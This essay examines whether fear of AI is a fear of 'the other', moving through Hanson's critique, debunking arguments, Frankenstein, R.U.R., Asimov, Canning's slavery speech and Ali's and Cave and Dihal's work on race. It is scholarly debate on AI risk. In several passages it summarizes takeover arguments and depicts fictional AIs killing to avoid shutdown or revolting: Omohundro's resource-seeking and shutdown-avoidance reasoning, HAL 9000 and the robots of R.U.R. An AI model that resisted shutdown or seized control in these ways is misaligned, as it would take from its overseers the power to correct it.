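# Is fear of AI a fear of the other? The othering critique of AI risk concern and the replies to it

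## What does it mean to call fear of AI a fear of the other?

The othering critique is an objection to the belief that artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe for humanity. Its proponents hold that people who fear advanced AI are reacting to it much as earlier generations reacted to foreigners, slaves and racialized peoples. The economist Robin Hanson made this charge in *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?*, an April 2023 essay in the online magazine Quillette. He wrote that humans have a long history of "othering", or "marking out groups to be treated with suspicion, exclusion, hostility, or domination". He added that most people now say they disapprove of othering, even towards animals, yet the othering of AIs was "gathering anxious respectability".

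Hanson was criticizing people he called "doomers". Eliezer Yudkowsky had demanded an indefinite worldwide shutdown of AI research in Time magazine, because he expected a superhumanly smart AI, built under anything like present conditions, to kill everyone on Earth. Ten thousand people had signed a milder petition for a six-month moratorium. Hanson attributed the alarm partly to prejudice, since some people recoil from the idea of a metal mind, and partly to fear of change when nobody knew what future AIs would be like. He described the AI systems that existed at the time as "quite weak".

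Hanson attacked AI risk concern, the view that advanced AI could kill humanity or permanently take away its power over its future. Defenders of this view reason roughly as follows. Developers may build a system of great capability, meaning it can get what it pursues even against opposition. The system may pursue something different from what humans want (goal divergence), so that its success would deprive them of something important. People may then no longer be able to correct the system or switch it off. Because none of these steps involves the system's origin or how oddly it thinks, defenders reply that strangeness has nothing to do with their fear. Hanson responds that the steps seem most likely to people who already see AI as a "them".

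### Othering, xenophobia and outgroups

An ingroup is a group that a person identifies with, and an outgroup is one that the person sees as outside it. Neither word implies hostility, but "othering" does. To other a group is to mark it out as essentially different and treat it with suspicion, exclusion or domination for that reason. Port officials are othering the crew of a foreign ship if they hold the ship back because the crew is foreign, but not if they hold it back because there is plague on board.

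*Othering, an Analysis* (Lajos Brons, 2015) traces the idea to Simone de Beauvoir's *The Second Sex* (1949) and, before that, to Hegel. Brons distinguishes crude othering from what he calls sophisticated othering. In the crude form, people simply assert that the other group is flawed, as in the old myth that women are irrational. In the sophisticated form, they reach that conclusion through an argument that tacitly assumes everyone is like them. His example is a Muslim teenager who learned that Brons was an atheist and concluded that Brons must be amoral. The teenager's own moral beliefs were religious, so he assumed that all moral beliefs were and that an atheist could not have any. Hanson's complaint against the doomers is similar. He says they credit peace among humans to goodwill and expect violence from AIs that lack it, whereas he thinks peace depends mostly on the threat of punishment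 and disapproval.

Brons adds that othering can portray the other as "radically alien" as well as inferior. The alien variant fits AI better, because people who worry about superhuman machines expect them to be more intelligent than humans.

Scholars of human inequality use "othering" to mean more than attitudes. In *Belonging without Othering*, powell and Menendian define it as a set of processes and structures, conscious or not, that deny people full membership in society, and human dignity, because of their group identity. They say an othered group can be rich or a majority, and that people may respect a group while fearing and despising it. An AI system's power would therefore not exclude it from the concept, but its not being human might. The definition assumes that the people shut out had a claim to membership, and it is an open question whether an AI system could have one. Hanson declined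 to speculate about when AIs might become conscious agents because he thought this would not much affect his analysis. That may be true of his economics, but the question matters a good deal to the charge of othering, because distrusting an object such as a bridge does not wrong it.

Xenophobia is fear or hatred of foreigners or strangers because they are foreign or strange. Lawyers also use the word for conduct. United Nations bodies largely treated xenophobia as part of racism, and in 2016 the Special Rapporteur Mutuma Ruteere offered a working definition that centred on the denial of equal rights (Verfassungsblog, 2026). Two UN committees have since written joint guidelines on xenophobia "toward migrants and those perceived as such", which, according to UN Geneva (2025), describe how it operates across societies and institutions. A machine has no nationality, and in arguments about AI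 the word usually means the feeling, or a habit of mind behind it.

### Four claims under one name

"You are othering the AIs" can mean at least four things, and proof of one is not proof of the rest.

The historical claim is that people have inherited their fear of AI from older stories, above all stories of slaves or created beings who rise against their masters. Hanson touches on this claim when he remarks that people have long speculated about conflicts with robots. A resemblance to the stories is weak evidence for it, because a true warning about a dangerous creation would resemble them too. To show that the fear came from the stories, a historian would need to establish who read what, and which features of the fear match the stories even though the argument from capability and goals does not require them.

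According to the psychological claim, the fear comes from the way human minds respond to outgroups, and it would arise even in someone who had never heard of Frankenstein. *Irrational AI-nxiety*, a psychologist's 2017 article in Quillette, gave an early version of this claim. It argued that in a violent past, natural selection favoured people who took fright at small signs of unfamiliar minds, such as tracks in the dirt. It saw the same habit in ghost stories, where death turns an ordinary person into a remorseless enemy for no stated reason, and in tales of aliens who cross the galaxy to plunder the Earth. Hanson argued similarly in a blog post, *Defy Your Neck-Hairs*, that humans follow a rule of thumb of being warier of things that differ more from what they know, and that this rule is misfiring with AI.

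Evidence that fear of AI is a fear of the other has to separate the effect of strangeness from the effect of danger. The Quillette psychologist expects wariness to grow with the apparent power of whatever left the signs, so the tracks of twenty people are scarier than the tracks of one. Somebody reasoning coolly about capability would also fear twenty more than one, so a finding that people are more afraid of more capable AI would fit both accounts. Experiments could do better by varying how alien a system seems while holding its power and goals fixed. Surveys could test whether people who are hostile to human outgroups are also more afraid of AI.

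Some psychological explanations of the fear don't involve outgroups. *The Psychology of AI Doom*, an essay published by the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, attributes alarm to the attention that alarming statements get and to people's wish to stay consistent with what they have already said, though it grants that any one person's motives are hard to guess. If the essay is right, some of the fear is biased for reasons unrelated to othering.

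The moral claim is that AI risk concern rests on arbitrary partiality, the habit of giving more weight to some beings because they are one's own. Hanson based his case for this on about a dozen conversations he recorded in 2023 with people who disagreed about AI risk. In *AI Risk Convo Synthesis*, he proposed that their disagreement was best explained by how partial each person felt towards "us" on an axis running from humans to AI. He compared this with partiality to one's own race or gender, or to natives over foreigners. As evidence, he reported that people who expected AIs to be selfish and deceptive also tended to think well of humans and to give AI experiences less moral weight. But he conceded that causality can run both ways, and someone who first became convinced that AIs would be dangerous might well end up with much the same views.

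The Forecasting Research Institute brought together people sceptical of AI risk and people worried about it to find out where they differed. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* reports that the two groups disagreed less when they considered the next thousand years and a broader range of severe outcomes. One key driver of the dispute was how long each group thought AIs would take to far surpass human abilities. This counts somewhat against Hanson's explanation, since a feeling about "us" and "them" should not weaken just because the time frame is longer. It does not refute him, because he expects partiality to influence people's forecasts as well. Settling the matter would require a measure of partiality that is not based on opinions about AI.

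Even a perfect measure would not fully prove the moral claim, because calling something "arbitrary" is a moral judgment. Parents favor their own children, and few people call that prejudice. The critic must also argue that distinguishing humans from AIs is more like distinguishing between races than like favoring one's family. Hanson presses the point by asking why people do not equally fear human descendants, who will differ from them just as much as AIs will.

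The political claim is that fear of AI protects a hierarchy. In one version, the hierarchy places humans above machines. Hanson notes that many critics find a civilization no longer run by humans unacceptable even if AIs earned their positions fairly. In another version, the hierarchy places some humans above others, and fear of AI belongs to people who are used to being on top. This version extends to machines a remark that powell and Menendian made about human politics, that to dominant groups "equality feels like oppression". Evidence for the political claim would have to show who gains from the fear, which measures it helps to justify, and whether it is strongest among those with the most status to lose, but the fear could serve the powerful and still be accurate.

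### What the origin of a fear can show

The historical and psychological claims are about where a belief came from. Using them to criticize the belief also requires what philosophers call a debunking argument, in which a belief loses support because its cause would have produced it whether or not it was true.

The Quillette psychologist gives the example of the glass walkway over the Grand Canyon, where visitors' palms sweat although they are completely safe. Their palms would sweat just the same if a bolt had worked loose, so a visitor who realises this should stop counting her sweaty palms as a reason to think the walkway is dangerous. But she would still have to know about the bolts to conclude that it is safe.

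Guy Kahane, in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments* (2011), sets out the general form, which in slightly adapted wording runs:

- Causal premise: X explains why S believes that p.
- Epistemic premise: X is an "off-track" process, one that does not track the truth about p.
- Conclusion: S's belief that p is unjustified.

The causal premise is hard to satisfy, because X has to explain the belief so fully that nothing that tracks the truth contributes to it. Kahane observes that Einstein might never have taken up physics if he had been more musical, but this does nothing to discredit relativity. Similarly, a researcher who first worried about AI risk because of science fiction may since have found good reasons for that worry.

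The epistemic premise is disputable when applied to fear. Kahane's examples are mostly evaluative beliefs, where the debunker can say that evolution selects for fitness, not moral truth. But detecting real danger helped our ancestors survive, and the psychologist accepts that strangers in the distant past often were a threat. The critic therefore has to show that a fear that was often accurate in the past is unreliable when its object is AI. The walkway comparison cannot show this, because people rely on engineers, not a theory of fear, to know that the glass will hold.

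Even where both premises hold, Kahane stresses that a debunking argument never shows p to be false, and that both sides of a dispute may be open to one. Hanson writes in *AI Risk Convo Synthesis* that being on the autistic spectrum plausibly makes him more tolerant of deviant styles of thought, but that this "doesn't obviously make me wrong". The people he diagnoses can say the same about their own views. Katia Vavova's *Irrelevant Influences* (2016) argues that if every belief shaped by upbringing or schooling were irrational, hardly any would survive. On her account, discovering such an influence should trouble a believer when it amounts to evidence of error, which it sometimes does.

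Debunking is most effective against beliefs that people hold by intuition, without further reasons, so it threatens some AI risk concerns more than others. The prediction that a capable system with divergent goals would escape control is backed by reasons that others can examine. The conviction that humans should not hand the future to machines, even peaceful ones, relies more on intuition, so Hanson's evolutionary explanation has most force against it. But Kahane objects to evolutionary debunking in general that evolution has shaped so many evaluative intuitions that an argument against one of them threatens to undermine the others. Hanson's preferred alternative, favour towards one's descendants, also has evolutionary origins.

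### Public fear and expert argument

Many people who fear AI have never read an argument about it. A YouGov survey of 20,810 American adults, which Hanson quoted in 2023, found that 46% were very or somewhat concerned that AI might end the human race. He also quoted a study by Ezra Karger and Philip Tetlock in which the median AI expert gave a 3.9% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the median superforecaster (someone with a strong record in prediction) gave 0.38%. Both findings are now dated, and they aren't directly comparable, because a person can be very concerned about a danger and still think it unlikely.

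If surveys found that people who are hostile to foreigners are also more likely to fear AI, that would help explain why the public is afraid and how a politician might exploit the fear, but it would be little evidence about whether a researcher's premises are true.

If othering lay behind the experts' alarm about AI, laypeople who had taken their warnings on trust would have reason to rely on them less. In *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)* (2015), Nathan Ballantyne describes how people give less weight to a thinker's word when they attribute a bias to that thinker. The philosopher Hilary Putnam, for example, kept his political views despite Robert Nozick's disagreement, partly because he regarded Nozick as biased. That wouldn't refute the experts' arguments, though. Kahane mentions a suggestion that Karl Marx's views on alienation came from a painful skin disease; to reject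 those views, a reader would still have to find flaws in Marx's reasons.

Bias can still enter expert argument. The premises of AI risk concern do not settle how probable goal divergence is, so researchers use judgement to arrive at a figure like 3.9%. Wariness of alien minds could raise such an estimate without leaving any trace in the written argument. To detect it, an investigator would have to study the researchers themselves, including the words they choose for AI and whether their estimates change when the evidence about goals and capability does.

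## Where does the story of the creation that turns on its maker come from?

If people have inherited their fear of AI from older stories, the obvious place to look is Mary Shelley's novel *Frankenstein; or, The Modern Prometheus* (1818). It supplied the plot that later writers copied, argued with or complained about. Tales of artificial servants are older, though, and *AI Narratives*, a 2020 collection of essays, has a chapter by Kevin LaGrandeur on artificial slaves in the Renaissance.

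In Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein*, the student Victor Frankenstein builds a man from parts of corpses and brings him to life. Victor cannot bear the sight of what he has made and runs away. The creature, who has not hurt anybody yet, teaches himself to speak and read by spying on a family of cottagers. The blind father receives him kindly, but the others drive him off as soon as they see him. He turns to revenge and kills Victor's young brother, then offers to live far from humans if Victor will make him a companion. Victor agrees, but changes his mind and destroys the unfinished female. The creature then kills Victor's closest friend and Victor's bride.

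Victor has two different fears in the novel. On the night he runs away, he is afraid of the creature's face. Later, he tears the female apart because she might refuse to keep a bargain that her mate made before she existed, and because the pair might have children and found a "race of devils". This second fear is about power and intentions, and Victor has some evidence for it, since the male has already killed a child. The male might never have done so if the first fear had not made Victor abandon him. The novel therefore contains both the recoil from strangeness that Hanson complains of and the reasoned worry that his opponents say they have.

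Readers have drawn opposite lessons from this. One is that nobody should make such a being. Shelley encouraged that reading in her introduction to the 1831 edition, where she wrote that any human attempt to "mock the stupendous mechanism of the Creator of the world" would have frightful effects. Richard Brinsley Peake had already put it into the title of his 1823 stage version, *Presumption*. The other lesson is that a maker must not abandon what he has made. An Aberystwyth University page on technophobia treats this as the novel's most distinctive theme, because Victor flees from the creature and accepts responsibility only when it is too late. *Imperial Monstrosities* (Ball, 2001), an article on the novel and the West Indies, adds that Victor's mistake may have been wrongly refusing a grown person's reasonable request, or provoking a killer by attacking him.

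The choice of lesson matters in practice. Anyone who thinks the mistake lay in creating the being will want similar projects stopped, while someone who blames the abandonment can accept the project and ask what its makers owe afterwards. (Whether mistreatment could provoke a real AI system to turn on people is an empirical question that no novel can answer.)

### Machines that take over and robots that revolt

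Samuel Butler's satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872) describes how machines could come to rule humans without revolting or bearing them ill will. A traveller reaches a country where a professor's treatise, "The Book of the Machines", persuaded people to destroy every machine invented in the previous 271 years. The professor grants that the machines of his day have little consciousness, but he points out that early animals had little either, and that machines have developed far more quickly. People supply machines with coal, repair them and build better ones, because anyone who neglects them loses out to a rival who doesn't. He expects machines to end up ruling humans strictly but keeping them alive, much as humans keep domestic animals.

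The professor's reason for objecting is more awkward for defenders of AI risk concern. He recoils from the thought that another kind of being could surpass his race, just as he recoils from the thought that his remote ancestors were not human. Butler was writing thirteen years after Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*, and he presumably expected readers to notice that the professor's ancestors were in fact not human. The professor shows the partiality that Hanson diagnosed a century and a half later, and Butler is at least half mocking him for it. But the professor also makes a forecast, and his prejudice doesn't show that the forecast is wrong.

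Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920) introduced the word "robot", from *robota*, the Czech word for forced labour such as serfs owed their lords. In the play, a factory makes robots out of artificial flesh and sells them to replace human workers, and governments arm them as soldiers. Helena Glory, a visitor who pities the robots, persuades one of the factory's scientists to make some of them more like people. The robots then organize, denounce humans as parasites and kill everyone except one builder, whom they spare because he works with his hands as they do. Radius, one of their leaders, says he wants no master and wants to be master over others. Another robot says that anyone who wants to be like people must kill and rule, and refers his listener to the history books.

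In Čapek's play, the robots become dangerous as they become more like humans. That fits poorly with the idea that people fear artificial beings because they seem alien. The audience is supposed to recognize the robots' motives, and the play's horror depends on the robots having learned them from us.

### Asimov's Frankenstein complex

Isaac Asimov, who read science fiction magazines as a teenager in the 1930s, soon tired of stories about robots that destroyed their creators. A University of Michigan site on his books quotes him calling the plot a "dull hundred-times-told tale" and objecting to its "purely faustian interpretation of science", the assumption that anyone who seeks forbidden knowledge must come to harm. He thought robots were artefacts like any other, and that manufacturers could build safeguards into them, just as they put hilts on knives and safety valves on pressure cookers.

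Asimov devised the Three Laws of Robotics as a safeguard and first stated them in full in the 1942 story "Runaround". Under the First Law, a robot may not harm a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. The Second requires it to obey human orders unless they conflict with the First. The Third requires it to protect itself unless that conflicts with the other two. Asimov presented himself as the pioneer of the harmless robot. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Frankenstein Monster* entry calls this claim "a trifle disingenuous", since Eando Binder and others had already written about sympathetic robots. Robohub's *The original I, Robot had a Frankenstein complex* recounts how Binder's robot Adam Link finds a copy of *Frankenstein* and realizes from it why people treat him so badly.

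Asimov first used the phrase "Frankenstein complex" in "Little Lost Robot", published in *Astounding Science Fiction* in March 1947 and later in *I, Robot* (1950). In the story, robots at a research station keep dragging physicists away from radiation that would not have hurt them, because the First Law forbids robots to let a human come to harm. The manufacturer secretly supplies a few robots that are forbidden to harm a human but not required to prevent harm. An exasperated physicist tells one of these robots to go and lose itself, and it hides among sixty-two others that look identical.

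The company's robot psychologist, Susan Calvin, wants all sixty-three robots destroyed. She tells her colleague Peter Bogert that all normal life resents domination, especially by an inferior. Robots are physically and to some extent mentally superior to humans, she says, and only the First Law makes them "slavish". Bogert replies, amused, that "this Frankenstein Complex you're exhibiting has a certain justification", and reminds her that the engineers have only modified the law. The hidden robot attacks her at the end of the story, so the first fictional character said to have a Frankenstein complex was an expert whose specific argument turned out to be right.

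Asimov's later definition, as quoted on the Aberystwyth page, was harsher: "the unreasoning human fear of robots". Because this definition includes "unreasoning", a critic who applies the term to someone must already have shown that the person has no good reasons for the fear. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction gives a more neutral sense, "the anxiety and distrust humans feel for robots". Psychologists who have named questionnaires after Frankenstein need something like this neutral sense, because they can measure fear with a questionnaire more easily than they can judge whether it is unreasonable.

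Asimov rejected the belief that a machine must turn on its maker however carefully the maker designs it, but he did not think robots would be safe without careful design. Even Bogert concedes that the fear explains why robots have a First Law "in the first place". Asimov's disagreement with people who worry about AI today would therefore be mostly about engineering. In his stories the manufacturer can build a law into a robot's brain so firmly that removing it makes the brain unstable, and he still found enough loopholes in the laws for a whole book. Defenders of AI risk concern say that nobody yet knows how to give a real system a rule that reliable.

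Asimov removed the rebellion from the old plot but kept the servitude, and the safety valve is also a form of bondage. Calvin's word "slavish" is deliberate, because in "Runaround" an engineer explains that the makers of the first talking robots, who were fighting off a ban, put "good, healthy slave complexes" into them.

### Slavery and race

In 1824, six years after *Frankenstein* appeared, the British Foreign Secretary, George Canning, used its story to argue against freeing slaves in the West Indies suddenly. On 16 March he presented the government's plan to improve their condition to the House of Commons. He said that an enslaved man had an adult's strength but "the intellect only of a child", and that freeing him at once would repeat the error of the hero of "a recent romance", who gives his creation the muscles of a giant, cannot give it "a perception of right and wrong", and discovers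 too late that he has made a monster.

Canning was attacking a policy that his chief opponent in the debate, Thomas Fowell Buxton, did not support. Buxton had just interrupted to say that he proposed freeing only the slaves' children, and Canning had welcomed the correction before he mentioned the monster.

This speech is valuable evidence for critics of AI risk concern because its argument resembles the one made about AI. It describes a being with great physical power and defective values, and warns that nobody could undo its release. People have used this kind of reasoning to keep other people enslaved. Canning also appealed openly to strangeness, reminding members that West Indian slavery differed from every other kind in the "physical alienation which arises from the indelible difference of colour".

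Canning's argument failed because its premise about the slaves' minds was false. He offered no evidence for the premise, and some of what he told the House counted against it. He said that courts in Dominica, Grenada and St Vincent already accepted slaves' testimony under certain conditions, and that custom already respected slaves' property. His prediction was tested ten years later, when the Slavery Abolition Act took effect on 1 August 1834. Most of the West Indian colonies held former slaves in a transitional "apprenticeship", but Antigua freed about 30,000 people outright, and no uprising followed. A zookeeper who reasons the same way about a tiger is correct, so the pattern of reasoning was not Canning's mistake. But the history gives people a reason to demand evidence when someone claims that a powerful being lacks a conscience, particularly if the speaker profits from keeping it under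 control.

Canning also left out that Shelley's creature speaks at length, knows right from wrong, and blames his crimes on the way people have treated him. Elizabeth Young, a literary scholar, suggests in *Black Frankenstein at the Bicentennial*, an essay for the magazine The Common Reader, that Canning most likely had the London stage version in mind, though "romance" sounds more like a novel. James Grande notes that Peake's play had turned the eloquent creature into a mute monster. This version was more useful to Canning, a minister who was asking slaves to wait, because a mute monster cannot complain about his maker.

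American defenders of slavery took up the comparison. In 1831 Nat Turner and his followers revolted in Virginia and killed about sixty white people. Young writes that during the debate on emancipation that followed, the pro-slavery author Thomas Dew repeated Canning's words almost exactly.

It is harder to establish that Shelley herself was writing about race. The historian H. L. Malchow, whose study Ball reports in detail, argued that the creature's appearance, diet, strength and swings between affection and vengefulness match European stereotypes of Africans in the period. He also noted that the reading journal Mary and Percy Shelley kept lists several titles that suggest an interest in race. Ball adds that a ship's captain in the novel compares the creature to "a savage inhabitant of some undiscovered island", and that Shelley began writing soon after a major slave revolt in Barbados.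 The Shelleys opposed slavery, but *Slavery and Race in Frankenstein*, a 2018 essay, argues that they were still influenced by the racial assumptions of their time.

Ball acknowledges, however, that recent biographies of Shelley imply that the slaves' cause made little impression on her. The novel also draws on Milton. The creature reads *Paradise Lost* and compares himself to both Adam and Satan, and that poem alone could account for the plot of a powerful outcast taking revenge on his maker. Malchow and Ball show that ideas about race were available to Shelley and probably coloured her descriptions, but not that the plot came from slavery.

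Writers soon used the image for many different groups. The critic Chris Baldick traced its use through the nineteenth century, and Crossref-it.info's *Images of the monster* summarizes his findings. Conservatives applied it to revolutionary crowds in France and, in England, to the working classes, Irish nationalists, trade unions and the inhabitants of Birmingham. Opponents of slavery also used it. Brewer's *Dictionary of Phrase and Fable* quotes the American abolitionist Charles Sumner predicting that the Southern Confederacy, which slaveholders founded in 1861, would be "the soulless monster of Frankenstein".

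Young argues in *Black Frankenstein* (2008) that the metaphor reinforced racial hierarchy but was even more useful to critics of racism, because it humanized the slave and blamed the owner. The Black comedian Dick Gregory, whom she discusses in *The Common Reader*, remembered cheering for the monster as a boy in a St. Louis cinema. He later decided he had cheered because the monster "was chasing what was chasing me". Canning, Sumner and Gregory could all use the image for their own ends, so its use is little evidence of what the next person to use it is thinking.

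The link with slavery is much plainer in stories about robots, which usually begin with somebody who wants work done for nothing. In *Enslaved Minds*, her chapter in *AI Narratives*, Kanta Dihal sets *R.U.R.*, the film *Blade Runner* and Jo Walton's Thessaly novels against the long history of slave revolts. People who achieved a life of ease, she argues, did so by handing their labour to an exploited underclass. Giving a machine muscle power raises no comparable problem, but giving it mental faculties does, and an intelligent machine that broke free might be as justified as a slave who did. (Dihal has also asked, with Stephen Cave, why fictional AIs so often look white, which complicates any simple equation of robot and slave.)

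Dihal's reading does not make the fear groundless. Slave owners were wrong to hold people by force, but they had reason to fear revolt, since those people wanted to be free and sometimes killed for it. A critic who says that robot stories express a master's fear of his slaves is therefore describing a situation in which the two sides' goals conflict. This is a strong reason to ask whether humans would be entitled to control an intelligent machine, but it does little to show that such a machine would be harmless.

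### From the story to the present argument

Most film robots that turn on people have a grievance or a taste for cruelty. In *Blade Runner*, the artificial man Roy Batty kills the head of the company that made him after learning that nothing can extend his four-year life. The research argument does not depend on such feelings. Steve Omohundro set out its central step in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). Suppose developers give a system a slightly wrong objective. Almost any objective is easier to achieve with more resources, and a system that has been switched off achieves nothing. A sufficiently capable system would therefore have reason to acquire resources and avoid being switched off, whether it was designing proteins or making paperclips. Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in the same year that such an AI would neither love nor hate people, but could use their atoms for something else.

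This contrast can help test where a person's fear came from. Someone who expects machines to take revenge for their servitude probably got that idea from fiction, because Omohundro's reasoning doesn't lead to it, while someone who expects indifference could have reached that view by following his argument. The test isn't perfect, because some fiction comes close to the argument too. In *2001: A Space Odyssey*, the computer HAL 9000 finds out that two astronauts plan to disconnect him. He kills one of them and tells the other that the mission is too important for him to let them jeopardize it.

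A critic might answer that indifference makes AI seem even more alien. Resentment is a human motive, and a creature who resents his maker can be reasoned with, as Shelley's creature was until Victor broke his word. An agent that would take people apart without any feeling about them is closer to the "radically alien" other that Brons described. The critic is right that the research argument portrays AI as stranger than the films do. But that strangeness is the argument's conclusion about what systems with badly specified objectives would do, and researchers can investigate whether they would do it.

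A shared plot also doesn't show a shared cause. The Praetorian Guard, the troops who protected Roman emperors, murdered several of them, and Machiavelli warned princes against relying on mercenaries. In each case, someone gives power to an agent with its own aims and later regrets it. People may keep telling this story because such betrayals keep happening. The guards who killed Caligula were Romans like him, so the plot can arise without fear of foreigners.

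In two important cases there is better evidence, because the people who first made the argument left a record of what they had read. In a 1951 lecture, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, the mathematician Alan Turing said we should expect machines to take control eventually, in the way Butler described in *Erewhon*. I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on codebreaking during the war, argued in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) that a machine cleverer than any human could design still better ones. He wrote that it would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He added that people seldom made this point outside science fiction, which he said was sometimes worth taking seriously.

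Turing and Good both knew the stories and said so, and fiction may well have given them the idea. But Turing expected machines to outstrip human thought because they would not die and could sharpen their wits by conversing with one another. Good expected it because designing machines is itself an intellectual task. Readers can assess these reasons without relying on fiction, and neither man supposed that the machines would hold a grudge.

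## What do scholars of race and empire find in fears of AI?

George Canning used a story about a manufactured creature to argue against freeing slaves quickly. Some present-day scholars claim more broadly that fear of AI belongs mainly to white people in the West and has as much to do with their position in the world as with machines. Syed Mustafa Ali, of the Open University in Britain, set out a detailed version of this claim in 2019 and extended it in *AI and/as Racialised Political Theology* (2024).

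### Ali on White Crisis

Ali uses "the World" to mean the hierarchy of peoples that Europeans began to build after Columbus crossed the Atlantic in 1492, with "the West" at the centre and "the Rest" at the edge. He treats whiteness both as an identity that exists only in relation to other racial identities and as an unspoken standard for judging everybody. What he calls a White Crisis happens when people who are not white challenge that standard and the power behind it, and white people feel threatened. In 2019 he described several books as expressions of such a crisis, including Lothrop Stoddard's *The Rising Tide of Color* (1920), Ronald Segal's *The Race War* (1966) and Douglas Murray's *The Strange Death of Europe* (2017). He counted the election of Donald Trump and the Brexit vote as responses to the latest White Crisis.

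If "the World" is a racial hierarchy, then the end of the world can mean the end of white dominance. Ali suggests reading predictions of an AI apocalypse with that meaning in mind.

Ali begins his history in the Middle Ages. The abbot Joachim of Fiore, who died in 1202, divided history into ages of the Father, the Son and the Holy Spirit, and he cast the Muslim ruler Saladin as a figure of the Antichrist. Columbus shared Joachim's outlook and dreamed of liberating Jerusalem. Ali argues that the Crusades gave Europeans a template for later conquests, and that Joachim's expectation of a catastrophe followed by a new age survived in secular form. He finds it in popular books that Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, called "Apocalyptic AI." In these books, robotics and AI researchers promise that intelligent machines will create a paradise, and that people will eventually have to upload their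 minds into machines to survive. Ali objects that Geraci's account barely mentions race.

White colonisers drew what Ali calls the "line of the human" between the people they regarded as human and the people they did not. He traces the idea to the psychiatrist and anti-colonial writer Frantz Fanon. The people excluded have contested the line ever since, and if everybody counts as human, being human no longer makes anyone superior. Ali suggests that whiteness is therefore becoming associated with the transhuman (a person enhanced by technology) and the posthuman (a successor who has left biology behind). In his account, transhumans will rank above humans as humans once ranked above subhumans, with much the same people on top.

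Ali concludes that talk of existential risk from AI may be a strategy for keeping white people dominant while others contest their dominance, though he says the strategy may be merely rhetorical. He also says that White Crisis contributes to the transhumanist project but is not its only cause.

In his bolder 2024 article, Ali borrows from Carl Schmitt, a German jurist and Nazi party member who defined the sovereign as whoever can decide to suspend the law and who thought modern theories of the state were secularized theology. Ali reasons that anyone who stands above the law occupies the place God once held, which he calls the "God-spot", and that whiteness is now trying to occupy it by turning into AI. Other critics had described AI as a tool of white supremacy, but Ali proposes "thinking about AI *as* white supremacy". As an example of standing above the law, he says that powerful states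 such as the United States and China have thwarted a United Nations treaty on lethal autonomous weapons, though China fits awkwardly into a theory about whiteness.

### What Ali's evidence can show

Ali's most concrete evidence is the make-up of the Apocalyptic AI community, which he described in 2019 as predominantly white, male and Western. He pointed to a magazine feature on "Earth's Guardians" whose photograph showed six people, all white Europeans. One photograph proves little, but his general description is plausible, and it is a good reason to ask what such a group might overlook. It does not show why the members believe what they do, since many British and American university departments had a similar make-up and studied subjects that are not frightening.

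His historical evidence consists mostly of resemblances. He cites a critic of transhumanism who hears an echo of Joachim in the title of Ray Kurzweil's book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. That is much weaker than the evidence about Turing and Good, who said they knew the stories. Even if someone found a chain of readers from Joachim to Kurzweil, it would explain Kurzweil's hopes better than it explains Omohundro's reasoning about a system that resists being switched off.

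Timing could support Ali's argument if fear of AI rose and fell with white anxiety. But he describes White Crisis as recurrent, so an episode of it can always be found to match a fear of AI. Stoddard's book came out in 1920, the same year as *R.U.R.*, and Segal's came out a year after Good's paper on the ultraintelligent machine. Ali draws no conclusion from these coincidences, and nobody should, because writers have been announcing the decline of the white race or of the West for over a century.

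A deeper problem is that Ali's account fits people who want advanced AI better than people who fear it. If AI is the means by which white people will rise above the rest of humanity, they ought to be eager to build it. Ali's answer draws on the geographer Alastair Bonnett, who found that in late nineteenth- and early twentieth-century Britain, warnings about the decline of the white race flourished in the same period as the boldest claims of white supremacy. Ali says people similarly present AI as both a threat to existence and the source of superabundance. This fits an entrepreneur who warns that AI could be catastrophic while raising money to build it, but not Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose demand for a worldwide shutdown would close off the escape route that Ali thinks white people are looking for.

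Ali also holds that the plausibility of an AI apocalypse should be judged politically, rather than philosophically or scientifically. Political analysis can explain why one danger gets more attention than another, but it cannot settle whether a capable system with a badly specified objective would resist correction, because that depends on how such systems work.

Ali is afraid of AI too, but he disagrees with the people he criticizes about whom it will serve. He expects it to sort, watch and kill people on behalf of those who already dominate. His 2024 article ends by recommending, as a model of resistance, the "Butlerian Jihad", the war against thinking machines in the backstory of Frank Herbert's *Dune* novels.

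### Cave and Dihal on white machines

In *The Whiteness of AI* (2020), Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal argue that English-speaking Western societies mostly portray AI as both "white" (the colour) and "White" (the ethnicity). They see a "white racial frame" behind this, the sociologist Joe Feagin's term for the stock of stereotypes, stories and images that places white people at the top of a hierarchy.

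They assembled four kinds of material:

- **Humanoid robots.** Research robots such as Nao and Pepper have white casings, and Sophia, a talking robot that Saudi Arabia made a citizen in 2017, has the face of a White woman.
- **Chatbots and voice assistants.** These have no skin, but they have accents and dialects. Cave and Dihal repeat a story from Ruha Benjamin's *Race After Technology* about a man on the team that taught Apple's Siri to recognize different kinds of English. He asked about African American English, and his boss replied that Apple products were "for the premium market".
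- **Stock images.** On 13 April 2020 they ran two Google image searches through the Tor browser, so that their own search histories and locations would not affect the results. "Artificial intelligence" produced many abstract brains and circuits, but the human hands were White and the humanoid robots were white. "Artificial intelligence robot" produced an even greater preponderance of white or White figures.
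- **Film and television.** White actors play the Terminator, RoboCop, the replicants of *Blade Runner* and Ava in *Ex Machina*, and White actors supply the voices of HAL 9000 and of Samantha in *Her*. The one Hispanic robot they found, Bender Rodríguez in the cartoon *Futurama*, has a White voice actor.

Cave and Dihal's simplest explanation for why AI is portrayed as White is that White designers and filmmakers treat White as the default without noticing. They think this is only part of the answer, because the same industries have often given aliens another race. Late nineteenth-century science fiction drew extraterrestrial invaders as East Asians, at a time when Western writers warned of a "Yellow Peril". The 1934 comic *Flash Gordon* did the same with its villain, the emperor Ming the Merciless. Critics of the later *Star Wars* films saw a West Indian caricature in the bumbling Jar Jar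 Binks and an antisemitic one in the slave trader Watto. Since filmmakers can imagine a nonhuman who isn't White, they conclude that making AI White is a choice.

They therefore add a second explanation, that audiences expect AI to be intelligent, professional and powerful, and that the white racial frame reserves those qualities for White people. The third is that White machines let people imagine a life of leisure without people of colour, even as servants. They cite advertisements for household robots, which show White families enjoying their free time and leave out the women of colour who now do much of the domestic work.

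### Fear of a stronger version of oneself

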